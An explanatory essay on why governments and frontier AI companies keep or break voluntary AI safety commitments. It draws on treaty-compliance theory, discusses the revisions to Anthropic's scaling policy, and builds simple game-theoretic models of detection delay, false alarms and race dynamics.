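# What makes states and companies comply with AI safety commitments

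## What has been promised on AI safety, and what counts as keeping a promise

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company or a government to do something that reduces the dangers of AI, such as testing a model before release or holding it back if the tests go badly. Companies and governments have made many such promises since 2023. The dangers they address range from faked images and cyberattacks to help with biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Nearly all are voluntary, meaning that no law requires anyone to make or keep them, and a company that breaks one pays no fine.

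Scholars of international law have studied for decades why states keep promises that nobody above them can enforce. AI safety commitments raise much the same question, and much of the scholars' vocabulary applies to them with one adjustment. Unlike a state that wants to amend a treaty, an AI company can often change its promise alone, by a vote of its own board.

### Four kinds of promise

It therefore helps to sort the promises by who makes them and who can change them. A company's safety framework is a published policy that ties particular model abilities to particular safeguards. The company writes it and can rewrite it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees attached to the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy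 Version 3.4* (2026), the company owes outsiders the new text and a record of the differences by the day a change takes effect.

In a joint pledge to a government, several companies accept the same text. No company can change the wording alone, but each decides how to carry it out.

Governments also make declarations to one another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Governments must negotiate again to change a declaration, but any signer can ignore it in the meantime. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers commonly complain that many government-led efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

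Finally, a legislature can write a promise into law, after which the promiser cannot loosen it. Drafters of joint pledges often anticipate this step. The accord that President Trump and a group of AI executives signed in September 2026 is voluntary, but its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic already describes how it complies with laws such as California's SB 53 in documents separate from its own policy, which it can revise.

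### The White House and Seoul pledges

The first large joint pledge dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, which brings the number to 16. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contain eight undertakings:

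1. Have insiders and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous abilities and flaws ("red-teaming").
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-made sound and images.
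6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments vary widely in how easily anyone could check them. A company either runs a bounty scheme for reported flaws or does not, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is part of the seventh undertaking. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) went through the text line by line to score the signers. They found the wording often vague and noted that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the companies' conduct. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially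 the same issues came into force.

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 was more demanding. It also began with 16 signers, nine of which had signed at the White House. The newcomers included Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the UK government had added further names by February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each organisation to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, explain how the organisation would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the signers promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign staff and resources to the task, to be open about how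 they carried it out (except for sensitive commercial information), and to explain what part outsiders play in judging the risks. The pledge restates most of the White House list as current good practice.

The Seoul text gives the companies that signed it a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so the same pledge can be strict for one company and require almost nothing of another. The companies' approaches also "may evolve", provided that the companies publish the change and their reasons.

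### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. That condition is called the capability threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

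One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards are called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, with exemptions for vetted users who need them. They also include security controls and continual attempts to break the defences, with bounties for outsiders who succeed. Anthropic promises to keep these safeguards or others at least as strong.

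The company tests its models, compares the results with the threshold, and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then inform the board and the trust. The comparison is the weak point, because people can honestly disagree about words like "significantly help" and the tests are not always conclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, for automating AI research, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

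### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a promise requires, whether or not the promise caused it. Crossen (2003) uses the word this way in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, a review of why states obey environmental treaties, and separates procedural obligations, such as filing a report, from substantive ones, such as controlling a polluting activity. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own policy, but the review covers procedure and not substantive outcomes. A clean result would show that the company wrote its reports and held its consultations, but not that the safeguards work.

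Some scholars would also ask whether the promiser honoured the spirit of the text. Crossen notes that this is hard to study empirically. Compliance here means following the letter of the text.

Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or harm that the promise caused. Researchers often settle for asking whether a promise changed what people did, rather than whether the underlying problem went away, because problems grow and shrink for many reasons.

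The depth of a promise is how far it requires a state or company to depart from what they would have done anyway. The idea comes from the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who applied it to treaties in 1996.

An example with invented numbers shows how compliance with a promise differs from the promise's depth and effect. Suppose a company would test each new model for ten days if it had promised nothing. If it promises ten days of testing, the promise has no depth, and the company complies in full without changing what it does. If it promises thirty days, the promise has a depth of twenty days. If it then tests for only twenty days, it breaks the promise but still tests for ten days more than it otherwise would have. Counting kept and broken promises would rank the first promise above the second, even though only the second had an effect.

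A company can comply fully with the White House commitments without changing anything. Where the September 2023 text refers to particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" made by the same company. If a signer then released only smaller and cheaper versions of its best existing model, the promises to red-team major releases and report on them would not apply. (The July 2023 wording covered only models stronger than anything then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company well behind OpenAI could have released its own best model ever without having to test it under the commitments.) A company that already red-teamed its models before signing can also comply by continuing to do so. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. They recommend that signers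 report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that others can tell whether the pledge made a difference.

### Promises rewritten before they apply

Some promises also apply only once a model reaches a specified threshold. A company can weaken such a promise before then without violating the version in force at the time.

The leading case is Anthropic's policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The company argues that if one developer stops while others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".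 In the current version, the promise to delay depends on the competition. It holds, for example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long commentary by thezvi on the policy's rewrite, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. These two observations are compatible, because the rewrite removed no existing protection but did drop the part of the old pledge that would have burdened the company most, and others had counted on that pledge. Anthropic had always intended the policy as a "living document", so one could argue that the right to revise it was part of the promise from the start. But that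 defence implies that the promise was weak all along, since a promise that a company may drop once it looks too burdensome commits the company to little.

Conduct counts as compliance only if the promise is still in force. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may well be more important than anything the company's general pledge brought about, but it was not compliance with that pledge, which Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier.

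Outcomes need four labels, because "kept" and "broken" alone would hide what happened in the February rewrite. A promise is kept if the promiser's behaviour matched the wording in force when the promise applied. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model, and it kept this promise for Claude Opus 4.6 by publishing one. A promise is broken if the behaviour did not match that wording, even if the lapse was small or the promiser made up for it later. It is also broken if the promiser loosens the wording after the condition that triggers the promise has arisen, while the required safeguard is still missing.

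A promise counts as weakened before it applied if its maker reduced its requirements before its condition was met. The dropped pause is one example. Another is a quieter change in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard before it had placed any model under that standard. The amended standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

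The remaining label, "impossible to judge", applies when the wording is too vague or the facts are not public. Much of the White House commitment on model weights falls under it. The companies did not promise to publish evidence of what they did, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences.

Broken promises vary widely in seriousness. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month limit. It said the definition of the interval was ambiguous, clarified the definition, and extended the limit to six months.

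The two main theories of compliance would explain this episode differently. On the managerial view, which Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out for treaties in 1995, most breaches come from unclear rules, lack of means and delay. The remedy is clarification, help and regular reporting, so a company that admits it missed a date and fixes the definition is doing roughly what it should. On the enforcement view, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom defended a year later, those who break demanding promises do so because they gain from it. Such promises hold only if someone detects and punishes breaches, so a supporter of this view would find it significant that the company that missed the limit was free to double it.

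## Two explanations of broken promises, lack of means and lack of motive

Both theories are compatible with Anthropic's missed deadline because each rests on a presumption that cannot be confirmed by counting breaches. Chayes and Chayes (1993) acknowledge this in *On Compliance*. Many international lawyers repeat that nearly every state keeps nearly all of its obligations. Realists, who explain world politics by power and self-interest, answer that states keep their word only while it benefits them. Chayes and Chayes ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, adds that a rate of compliance needs a denominator, and it is far from clear what the denominator would be.

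Chayes and Chayes want to know how to improve compliance, so they start from a presumption they find useful, that states generally tend to comply, and then look for what gets in the way.

### The managerial argument

One reason for the presumption is that decisions take time and effort. A government cannot reconsider whether to follow each treaty every time it applies, so officials follow the rule until something important changes. Government departments also run on standing rules, and a treaty becomes one of them. Officials who dislike a treaty tend to argue over what it means, because it is hard to persuade colleagues to violate it outright.

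Interests also affect compliance. No state has to sign a treaty that does not suit it, and governments usually bargain over the text at length, both internally and with each other. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear its position with the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Chayes and Chayes believe that officials partly discover the national interest through such bargaining. They suspect that if a treaty is often breached, the original bargain did not suit those bound by it.

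States also accept that treaties oblige them. Chayes and Chayes consider the care governments take in drafting treaties the strongest sign of this, since nobody would haggle for years over words that constrained no one. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments would draft just as carefully if they felt no duty but expected to suffer consequences for an obvious breach.

If states tend to comply, their breaches need explaining. Chayes and Chayes trace most of them to ambiguity, limited capacity and the passage of time. Ambiguity arises because negotiators cannot foresee every case and often settle a dispute with a phrase that each side can read its own way. More detail does not necessarily help, since a long list of forbidden acts invites people to look for whatever the list omits. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, forbade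 governments to impose quotas on imports. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competitors, US trade lawyers under President Nixon invented an arrangement by which the Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their own sales. The United States had imposed no quota, and whether it had broken the treaty remained arguable. (The example also suggests that ambiguity is handy for a government that wants to evade a rule, so an unclear text and a motive to cheat can go together.)

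Capacity means the money, staff, knowledge and authority needed to carry out a promise. Any state can refrain from exploding a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to change what power stations and drivers do. That takes laws, inspectors and scientific advice, and a poor state may be short of all three. Such changes also take years, so a survey soon after signing will count delays as breaches. Negotiators often plan for this by starting with a weak agreement and tightening it later.

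As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes think of these factors as defences. If the other parties accept the excuse, nobody has technically violated anything. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some governments cheat on purpose, and that some joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to keep them, but they think wilful violation is infrequent. Their support for that claim is thin. It consists of general familiarity with foreign affairs and a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of two centuries of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

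On this diagnosis, punishment can do little to improve compliance. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes argue that sanctions are too costly and too hard to organise to be a reliable tool. They call the effort to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time". Alter describes this as the most extreme position in the debate in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* Chayes and Chayes also doubt the legitimacy of sanctions, because only major powers can impose them alone and they work mostly against weak states.

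Chayes and Chayes also don't think perfect compliance is necessary. American police tolerate average interstate highway speeds perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and a treaty can likewise survive a fair number of breaches if they don't threaten its central bargain. The tolerable number depends on how much the other parties have staked on the promise, and is presumably very small for a promise meant to prevent a catastrophe.

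Better procedures for settling disputes address ambiguity, while money and technical help address a lack of capacity. Openness about what each party does should, over time, bring national decisions into line with the agreed standard. When a party seems to be in breach, the others ask it to explain itself, in public and in private, and then remove its excuses one at a time. Once it has no excuses left, it must either comply or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

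### The enforcement reply

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties and seldom punish one another, but they dispute what this shows. They imagine a school board member checking whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. High compliance may likewise reflect undemanding treaties, since states choose which treaties to join and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

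This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who sign a promise are often those who would have kept it anyway. High compliance may show only that most treaties have little depth. Keohane's forty cases fit this reading at least as well as the managerial one. The United States may have rarely found its commitments inconvenient because it avoided making inconvenient ones.

Where a treaty does require a sacrifice, each side may gain by cheating while the other keeps its word. To deter cheating, the punishment must be at least as large as the gain. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of an environmental agreement, where deterring a state that would save $20 million by breaking the agreement takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save $2 million. Promises that require more therefore need stronger punishment. A successful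 threat prevents the breach and leaves no punishment to observe, so one would expect sanctions to be rare whether threats worked or were irrelevant.

A selection effect should distort a list of violations less than a list of treaties, because demanding promises without adequate punishment are broken more often and so appear on the list. Downs and colleagues therefore look at how states broke the GATT rules. Hardly anyone, including the governments responsible, argued that European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta came from confusion about what other members expected. Scholars rarely cited a lack of capacity either. Governments broke the rules because domestic producers wanted protection and rewarded the politicians who supplied it. Those politicians had little desire for harsher penalties, since any of them might need to break the rules in the next recession. They preferred penalties high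 enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough that they could still break the rules when pressure at home became severe.

When the members later agreed to freer trade, they also strengthened the penalties. Under GATT, the offending state could veto a ruling, and the members used formal sanctions only once. The United States sometimes acted without authorisation, and between 1974 and 1994 it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT. Under GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), members authorise retaliation automatically unless they unanimously reject it. Downs also reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These findings suggest that negotiators who want deep commitments also want enforcement. They do not show that enforcement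 made states keep the commitments, since the negotiators could have been wrong about its effect.

Supporters of the managerial view answer that a weak treaty may be a first step towards a strong one, and that demanding penalties at the outset might keep states from joining at all. Downs himself expects enforcement to matter less among young institutions, where agreements often consist of general principles that nobody gains by breaking. A regime's early years are therefore weak evidence for either theory.

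Some deep agreements also need almost no policing, because punishment is needed only where a party would gain by breaking its promise. Alter gives the example of air traffic control, where governments agree that pilots who cross borders, and the controllers who guide them, must know basic English and a common set of commands. Some governments might not require this without the agreement, but nobody has much reason to cheat, because an airline that ignored the system would risk a crash.

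Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, new ideas and changes in prices have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They respond that policymakers do not know how to bring about such changes on purpose but do know something about penalties.

A harder problem is that writers disagree about what counts as enforcement. International lawyers usually mean the penalties that a treaty provides for. Downs includes anything a party might threaten in order to cancel the gain from cheating, such as withholding a loan or excluding the cheat from an unrelated deal. Chayes and Chayes say that likely exposure deters a cheat even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that exposure matters because of how others react to it, and they count that reaction as enforcement. Alter concludes that the two camps disagree less than they think and recommends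 using both methods, which Jonas Tallberg found the European Union does. But a theory that counts every unpleasant consequence as punishment can explain any kept promise after the fact. To test it, researchers have to specify beforehand what the promiser could lose and who would impose the loss.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It is about what people do when a rule is clear and they have the means to follow it, but following it is burdensome.

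### Reputation, retaliation and pressure from within

A party that breaks its word may lose others' trust in its promises. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) explains how this could restrain a state that cares only about its own interests. A good reputation is valuable because other states give more in return for promises they believe. But observers learn something new about a state only when it does something they did not expect. Iceland would gain no reputation by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a government in the middle of a civil war would lose none by neglecting an environmental treaty, because observers would expect both.

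Suppose observers expect a trusted state to keep promises that cost it up to 10, and a distrusted state to keep promises that cost it up to 4 (the numbers are invented). If a promise costs 7, the trusted state damages its reputation by breaking it, and the distrusted state improves its reputation by keeping it. Both states keep a promise that costs 2 and break one that costs 15, and neither state's reputation changes in either case. Concern for reputation therefore encourages states to keep promises of moderate cost, but not the most expensive ones, where that encouragement might be most wanted.

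A state can also have a good reputation in trade and a bad one in environmental matters, and so have a reason to protect only the first. The form of a promise affects how much others rely on it. Guzman argues in *Design of International Agreements* that non-binding agreements are less credible than treaties, and that agreements without monitoring are also less credible, because monitoring identifies and publicises violations.

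Reciprocity and retaliation are more direct. A state that practises reciprocity stops cooperating with a party that has stopped cooperating with it. A state that retaliates also imposes a separate penalty. Reciprocity is easy for two countries that have lowered tariffs for each other. It works badly for clean air, because a state cannot shut a violator out of the benefit. Downs also notes that states have less incentive to punish as the number of members grows, though he suggests that they might still police their own industries less strictly to avoid falling behind. A competitor clause, which lets an AI company lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them, follows the same logic. The clause may give rivals a reason to comply, but if one cheats anyway, several companies end up unsafe instead of one.

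The political scientist Xinyuan Dai argues in *Why Comply?* (2005) that a government's decision to comply reflects how much electoral leverage domestic groups have and how well informed they are. On this account, an international body with no power to punish could still change what governments do by publishing information that voters then use. Dai illustrates the argument with the European agreements on acid rain.

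Groups that lose from compliance can also organise, as the world politics blog Duck of Minerva (2013) notes in discussing a paper by Stephen Chaudoin, so publicity may mobilise a promise's opponents as well as its supporters. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, models the competition between such groups and concludes that democratic institutions improve compliance only under certain conditions. Rickard, in *Democratic Differences*, studied democratic members of GATT and the WTO from 1980 to 2003 and found that those with majoritarian elections, in which the winner takes the seat, were more likely to break the trade rules.

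Penalties and goodwill can interfere with each other. According to Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, studies of private contracts provide some evidence that people who would have kept a bargain voluntarily become less willing to do so once an outsider can force them. Scott and Stephan argue that the same could happen between states, and that many agreements would work best with limited coercion or none. Their evidence comes from individuals, so applying it to states or companies relies on analogy.

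### When the promiser is a company

The treaty scholars wrote about governments, and companies differ from governments in ways that matter to both theories. The managerial argument about the effort of making decisions is somewhat weaker for companies. Many departments and sometimes a legislature have to agree before a state changes course, whereas a chief executive and a board can reopen a safety promise within days. An employee who wants to hold a company to its old rule also has fewer procedures to use than a civil servant would.

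Lack of means is also a weaker excuse, though not for every promise. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model controls the release itself, much as a state controls its own nuclear tests. It can try and still fail at harder tasks, such as protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service or measuring an ability for which no good test exists. A government that promises to reduce the risks of AI must change what private companies do, as it must when it promises to cut sulphur emissions.

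Dai's two conditions, leverage and information, are useful here even though companies hold no elections. Employees often know whether their company is keeping its word, and they can leave or speak out, which hurts the company most when they are hard to replace. But if they own shares, a delayed release costs them money. Investors have a great deal of leverage and some reason to want safety, because a disaster could destroy what they own, but the profit from an early release comes sooner and is more certain. The public would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe, but it does not elect the board and knows mostly what the company chooses to publish.

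AI companies are poor enforcers of each other's safety commitments. A state harmed by a breach of an arms treaty wants the breach to stop. An AI company may resent a rival that wins customers by skipping tests, but it may also welcome the excuse to skip its own. Either way, it has little reason to take on the burden of punishing the rival when all its other competitors would benefit.

The biggest difference is that a company can rewrite its promise alone. Treaties change too, and Chayes and Chayes think that lasting ones have to. Many treaties also allow states to withdraw, which is not a violation but may weaken the wider arrangement. On the managerial view, a company that rewrites its promise may have learned that the old rule was bad. On the enforcement view, rewriting is an easy way to cheat, because a company can cancel a burdensome obligation before it comes due and keep a clean record.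 The company may even include an exit in the original promise, like the politicians who preferred mild trade penalties.

### What each view predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about the record of AI promises:

| | Managerial view | Enforcement view |
|---|---|---|
| Which promises fail | Vague or technically difficult ones, even if they are cheap | Costly ones, even if they are clear and easy to carry out |
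| Who fails | New or small companies, and governments with few experts | Whoever gains most from a breach, including the richest and ablest companies |
| When they fail | Soon after signing, with improvement as staff and procedures catch up | When the cost falls due, for example as a rival prepares a stronger model |
| Whether they hide it | Seldom: they admit the lapse and seek to clarify the rule | Yes, if exposure would bring punishment; otherwise they may breach openly or rewrite the promise |
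| Which remedy works | Clearer wording, technical help and regular reporting | Outside detection, with a penalty larger than the gain |

Some of these signs don't distinguish well between the two explanations, because expensive promises are often difficult too. Security against state-backed hackers is both, so a company's failure to achieve it doesn't favor either explanation. Promises that are expensive but clear and feasible, such as a pledge to delay a release, are much more informative, as are promises that are cheap but hard to interpret, such as a duty to report "significant" risks.

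Candour is also consistent with both explanations. A company that admits a lapse when nobody can fine it may be cooperative, or it may have nothing to fear. Reporting could improve conduct under either explanation, because it helps to clarify rules and exposes cheats. Improved conduct would be stronger evidence of a lack of means if it followed technical help without a greater risk of exposure, and of a lack of motive if it came after companies faced a penalty without receiving help.

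If reputation restrains companies, they should keep moderately costly promises when they expect to need the trust of customers or governments again, and break the costliest ones once everyone expects them to. Dai's argument implies that companies will behave better where employees or customers know what is going on and can punish the company for breaking a promise. If penalties crowd out voluntary effort, companies should do less beyond what the law requires after a legislature introduces penalties than they did before, for instance by volunteering fewer reports of their own mistakes.

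## A simple model of when a costly promise is kept

On the enforcement view, a costly promise is kept only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. The speed of detection also matters, because a later penalty deters less. A small model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how much speed matters. The same model can include the managerial concern about honest parties who look guilty.

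### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

Suppose two frontier developers have each promised a safeguard that slows them down, such as a month of testing before every release. While both keep the promise, each earns R per period. A company that secretly drops the safeguard gets to market first and earns T per period, which is more than R. After L periods its rival finds out and drops the safeguard as well. Neither company ever restores it, and from then on each earns P per period, which is less than R because neither has an edge any more and both run a higher risk of an accident.

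Companies prefer money now to money later. The discount factor d measures how much: a company values next period's earnings at d times the same earnings today. Keeping the promise for ever is then worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

Breaking it brings T for L periods and P afterwards, which is worth

[T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L] / (1 − d).

The company keeps its promise if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, the condition is

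d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the invented values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30, and the right-hand side of the condition is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, the promise holds if the rival discovers a breach within six periods and fails at seven. (Cheating is worth 28.7 in the first case and 30.9 in the second.)

If a larger gain from cheating raises T to 7, the right-hand side rises to two thirds and the longest tolerable delay falls to three periods. Once T exceeds 21, even discovery after one period comes too late. Downs and colleagues found a similar limit in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of punishment were enough to support a treaty that cut tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grew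 faster than the treaty's benefits.

L includes both the time a rival needs to discover a breach and the time it needs to respond. If a company learns of a breach at once but takes two periods to change its plans, the cheat still benefits for two periods. The discount factor d also has to reflect the chance that the game ends. If the race has a 20 percent chance of ending each period, d falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the original promise survives a delay of at most two periods. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that very rapid progress could turn the race into something like a game played once, which leaves little room for retaliation.

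### False alarms

So far an honest company has always looked honest. In practice a vague rule or a failed attempt to comply can make it look guilty. Suppose that in each period there is a 0.1 chance that one of two honest companies does so, and that one alarm ends cooperation for good. Call the value of keeping the promise V. The company earns 3 now. Next period it is back in the same position with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it is in the collapsed state, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Therefore

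V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 10),

which gives a V of about 20.5. Mistakes alone have destroyed nearly a third of the original 30, although nobody cheated.

False alarms also make cheating more attractive, since a company that expects cooperation to collapse anyway has less to lose. If a false alarm can also cut short a company's cheating, the condition for keeping the promise has the same form as before, with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in place of d. The longest tolerable delay falls from six periods to three. Supporters of the enforcement view therefore have their own reason to want clear rules.

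| False alarms per period | Response to an alarm | Value of keeping the promise | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Permanent collapse | 30 | 6 periods |
| 10% | Permanent collapse | 20.5 | 3 periods |
| 2% | Permanent collapse | 26.9 | 5 periods |
| 10% | Collapse for five periods, then a fresh start | 24.6 | 2 periods |

Clearer rules and forgiveness are both managerial remedies, but they have opposite effects on how fast cheating must be detected. Clearer rules that cut false alarms to 2 percent raise the value of honesty and give the rival more time to catch a cheat. A fresh start after five periods also makes honest companies better off, but it forgives cheats too, so detection has to be faster. Forgiveness is still worthwhile if detection is fast enough. Askell and colleagues recommend a degree of it because it can stop a misreading from setting off a cycle of distrust.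 They also note that an unclear agreement may leave companies with no bright line to respond to.

Downs, drawing on work with David Rocke on arms races and trade, discusses the same problem for states. Under tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, one mistaken accusation can start a spiral of retaliation. Downs prefers to keep the penalty heavy and require more evidence before anyone applies it, with the most evidence required where information is poorest. A rival that waits for stronger evidence responds later, which lengthens L. Waiting also exposes leaders to the charge of ignoring violations, so they may instead retaliate against breaches that never happened.

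### Escape clauses

In this model, some breaches are too tempting for any penalty to prevent. Suppose T is usually 5 but occasionally jumps to 25, as it might for a trade minister in a deep recession. If every breach ends cooperation for good, the first jump destroys an agreement that served both sides well in ordinary times. An escape clause avoids this by letting a party openly suspend its obligation, accept some loss for doing so, and return later. If suspending carried no loss, parties would also do it when T was 5.

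Downs and Rocke see GATT's deliberately mild penalties as a substitute for such a clause. According to Downs, governments could not say in advance exactly when they would want to break the trade rules, and they feared that rivals would exploit a clause permitting violations on demand.

This reasoning applies poorly to the most serious AI promises. A few months of illegal tariffs do limited damage, and the parties can go back to the old rule. A company that suspends a promise not to release a catastrophically dangerous model may do irreversible harm, and the temptation to suspend it may well be strongest when the model is most capable. An escape clause makes more sense for promises such as reporting deadlines, where a lapse is easy to repair.

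### Dilemma or assurance

Because T is larger than R, each company in the model would profit in the short run from breaking its promise, even if it were sure the other would keep its own. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so each side prefers to comply if it is sure the other will. Such an agreement needs no penalty, but it can still fail if the two sides don't trust each other.

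Suppose T changes to 2, R stays at 3 and P at 1, and a company earns nothing if it complies while its rival does not. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p and breaking the promise is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The company complies if p is at least one half. If it would lose 3 by complying alone, instead of earning nothing, it needs to be at least 80 percent confident that the rival will comply. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation, all of which appear in this calculation: more trust, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

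Repetition makes the two games more alike. If a breach in the repeated dilemma would be discovered soon enough, each company does best by keeping its promise to a rival that keeps its own. But if each expects the other to cheat from the start, both will cheat. So meeting the condition on d^L makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it.

Writers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the answer depends on the probability that building superintelligent AI ends in catastrophe. Suppose that a successful builder gains W, that everyone loses D in a catastrophe, and that nobody gains or loses if nobody builds. If the probability of catastrophe is q, a company whose rival has stopped has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD from going ahead. It prefers to stop too once q exceeds W / (W + D).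 This threshold is 50 percent if D equals W, 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

The post concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible given several company leaders' risk estimates, and that verification is the hard part. But each company acts on its own estimate. If the threshold is 10 percent, a company that puts the risk at 15 percent is in an assurance game, while a rival that puts it at 5 percent still wants to build whatever the other does. If the cautious company knows this, it has no reason to trust the rival's promise.

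*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about rivalry between states, which it treats as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. This result depends largely on the formula leaving out any catastrophe that harms both sides.

Public statements do not settle the matter either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who each told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because they also prefer everyone complying to nobody complying. It would be more revealing to know whether a company would carry on if it were certain that all its rivals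 had stopped.

### Models of AI races

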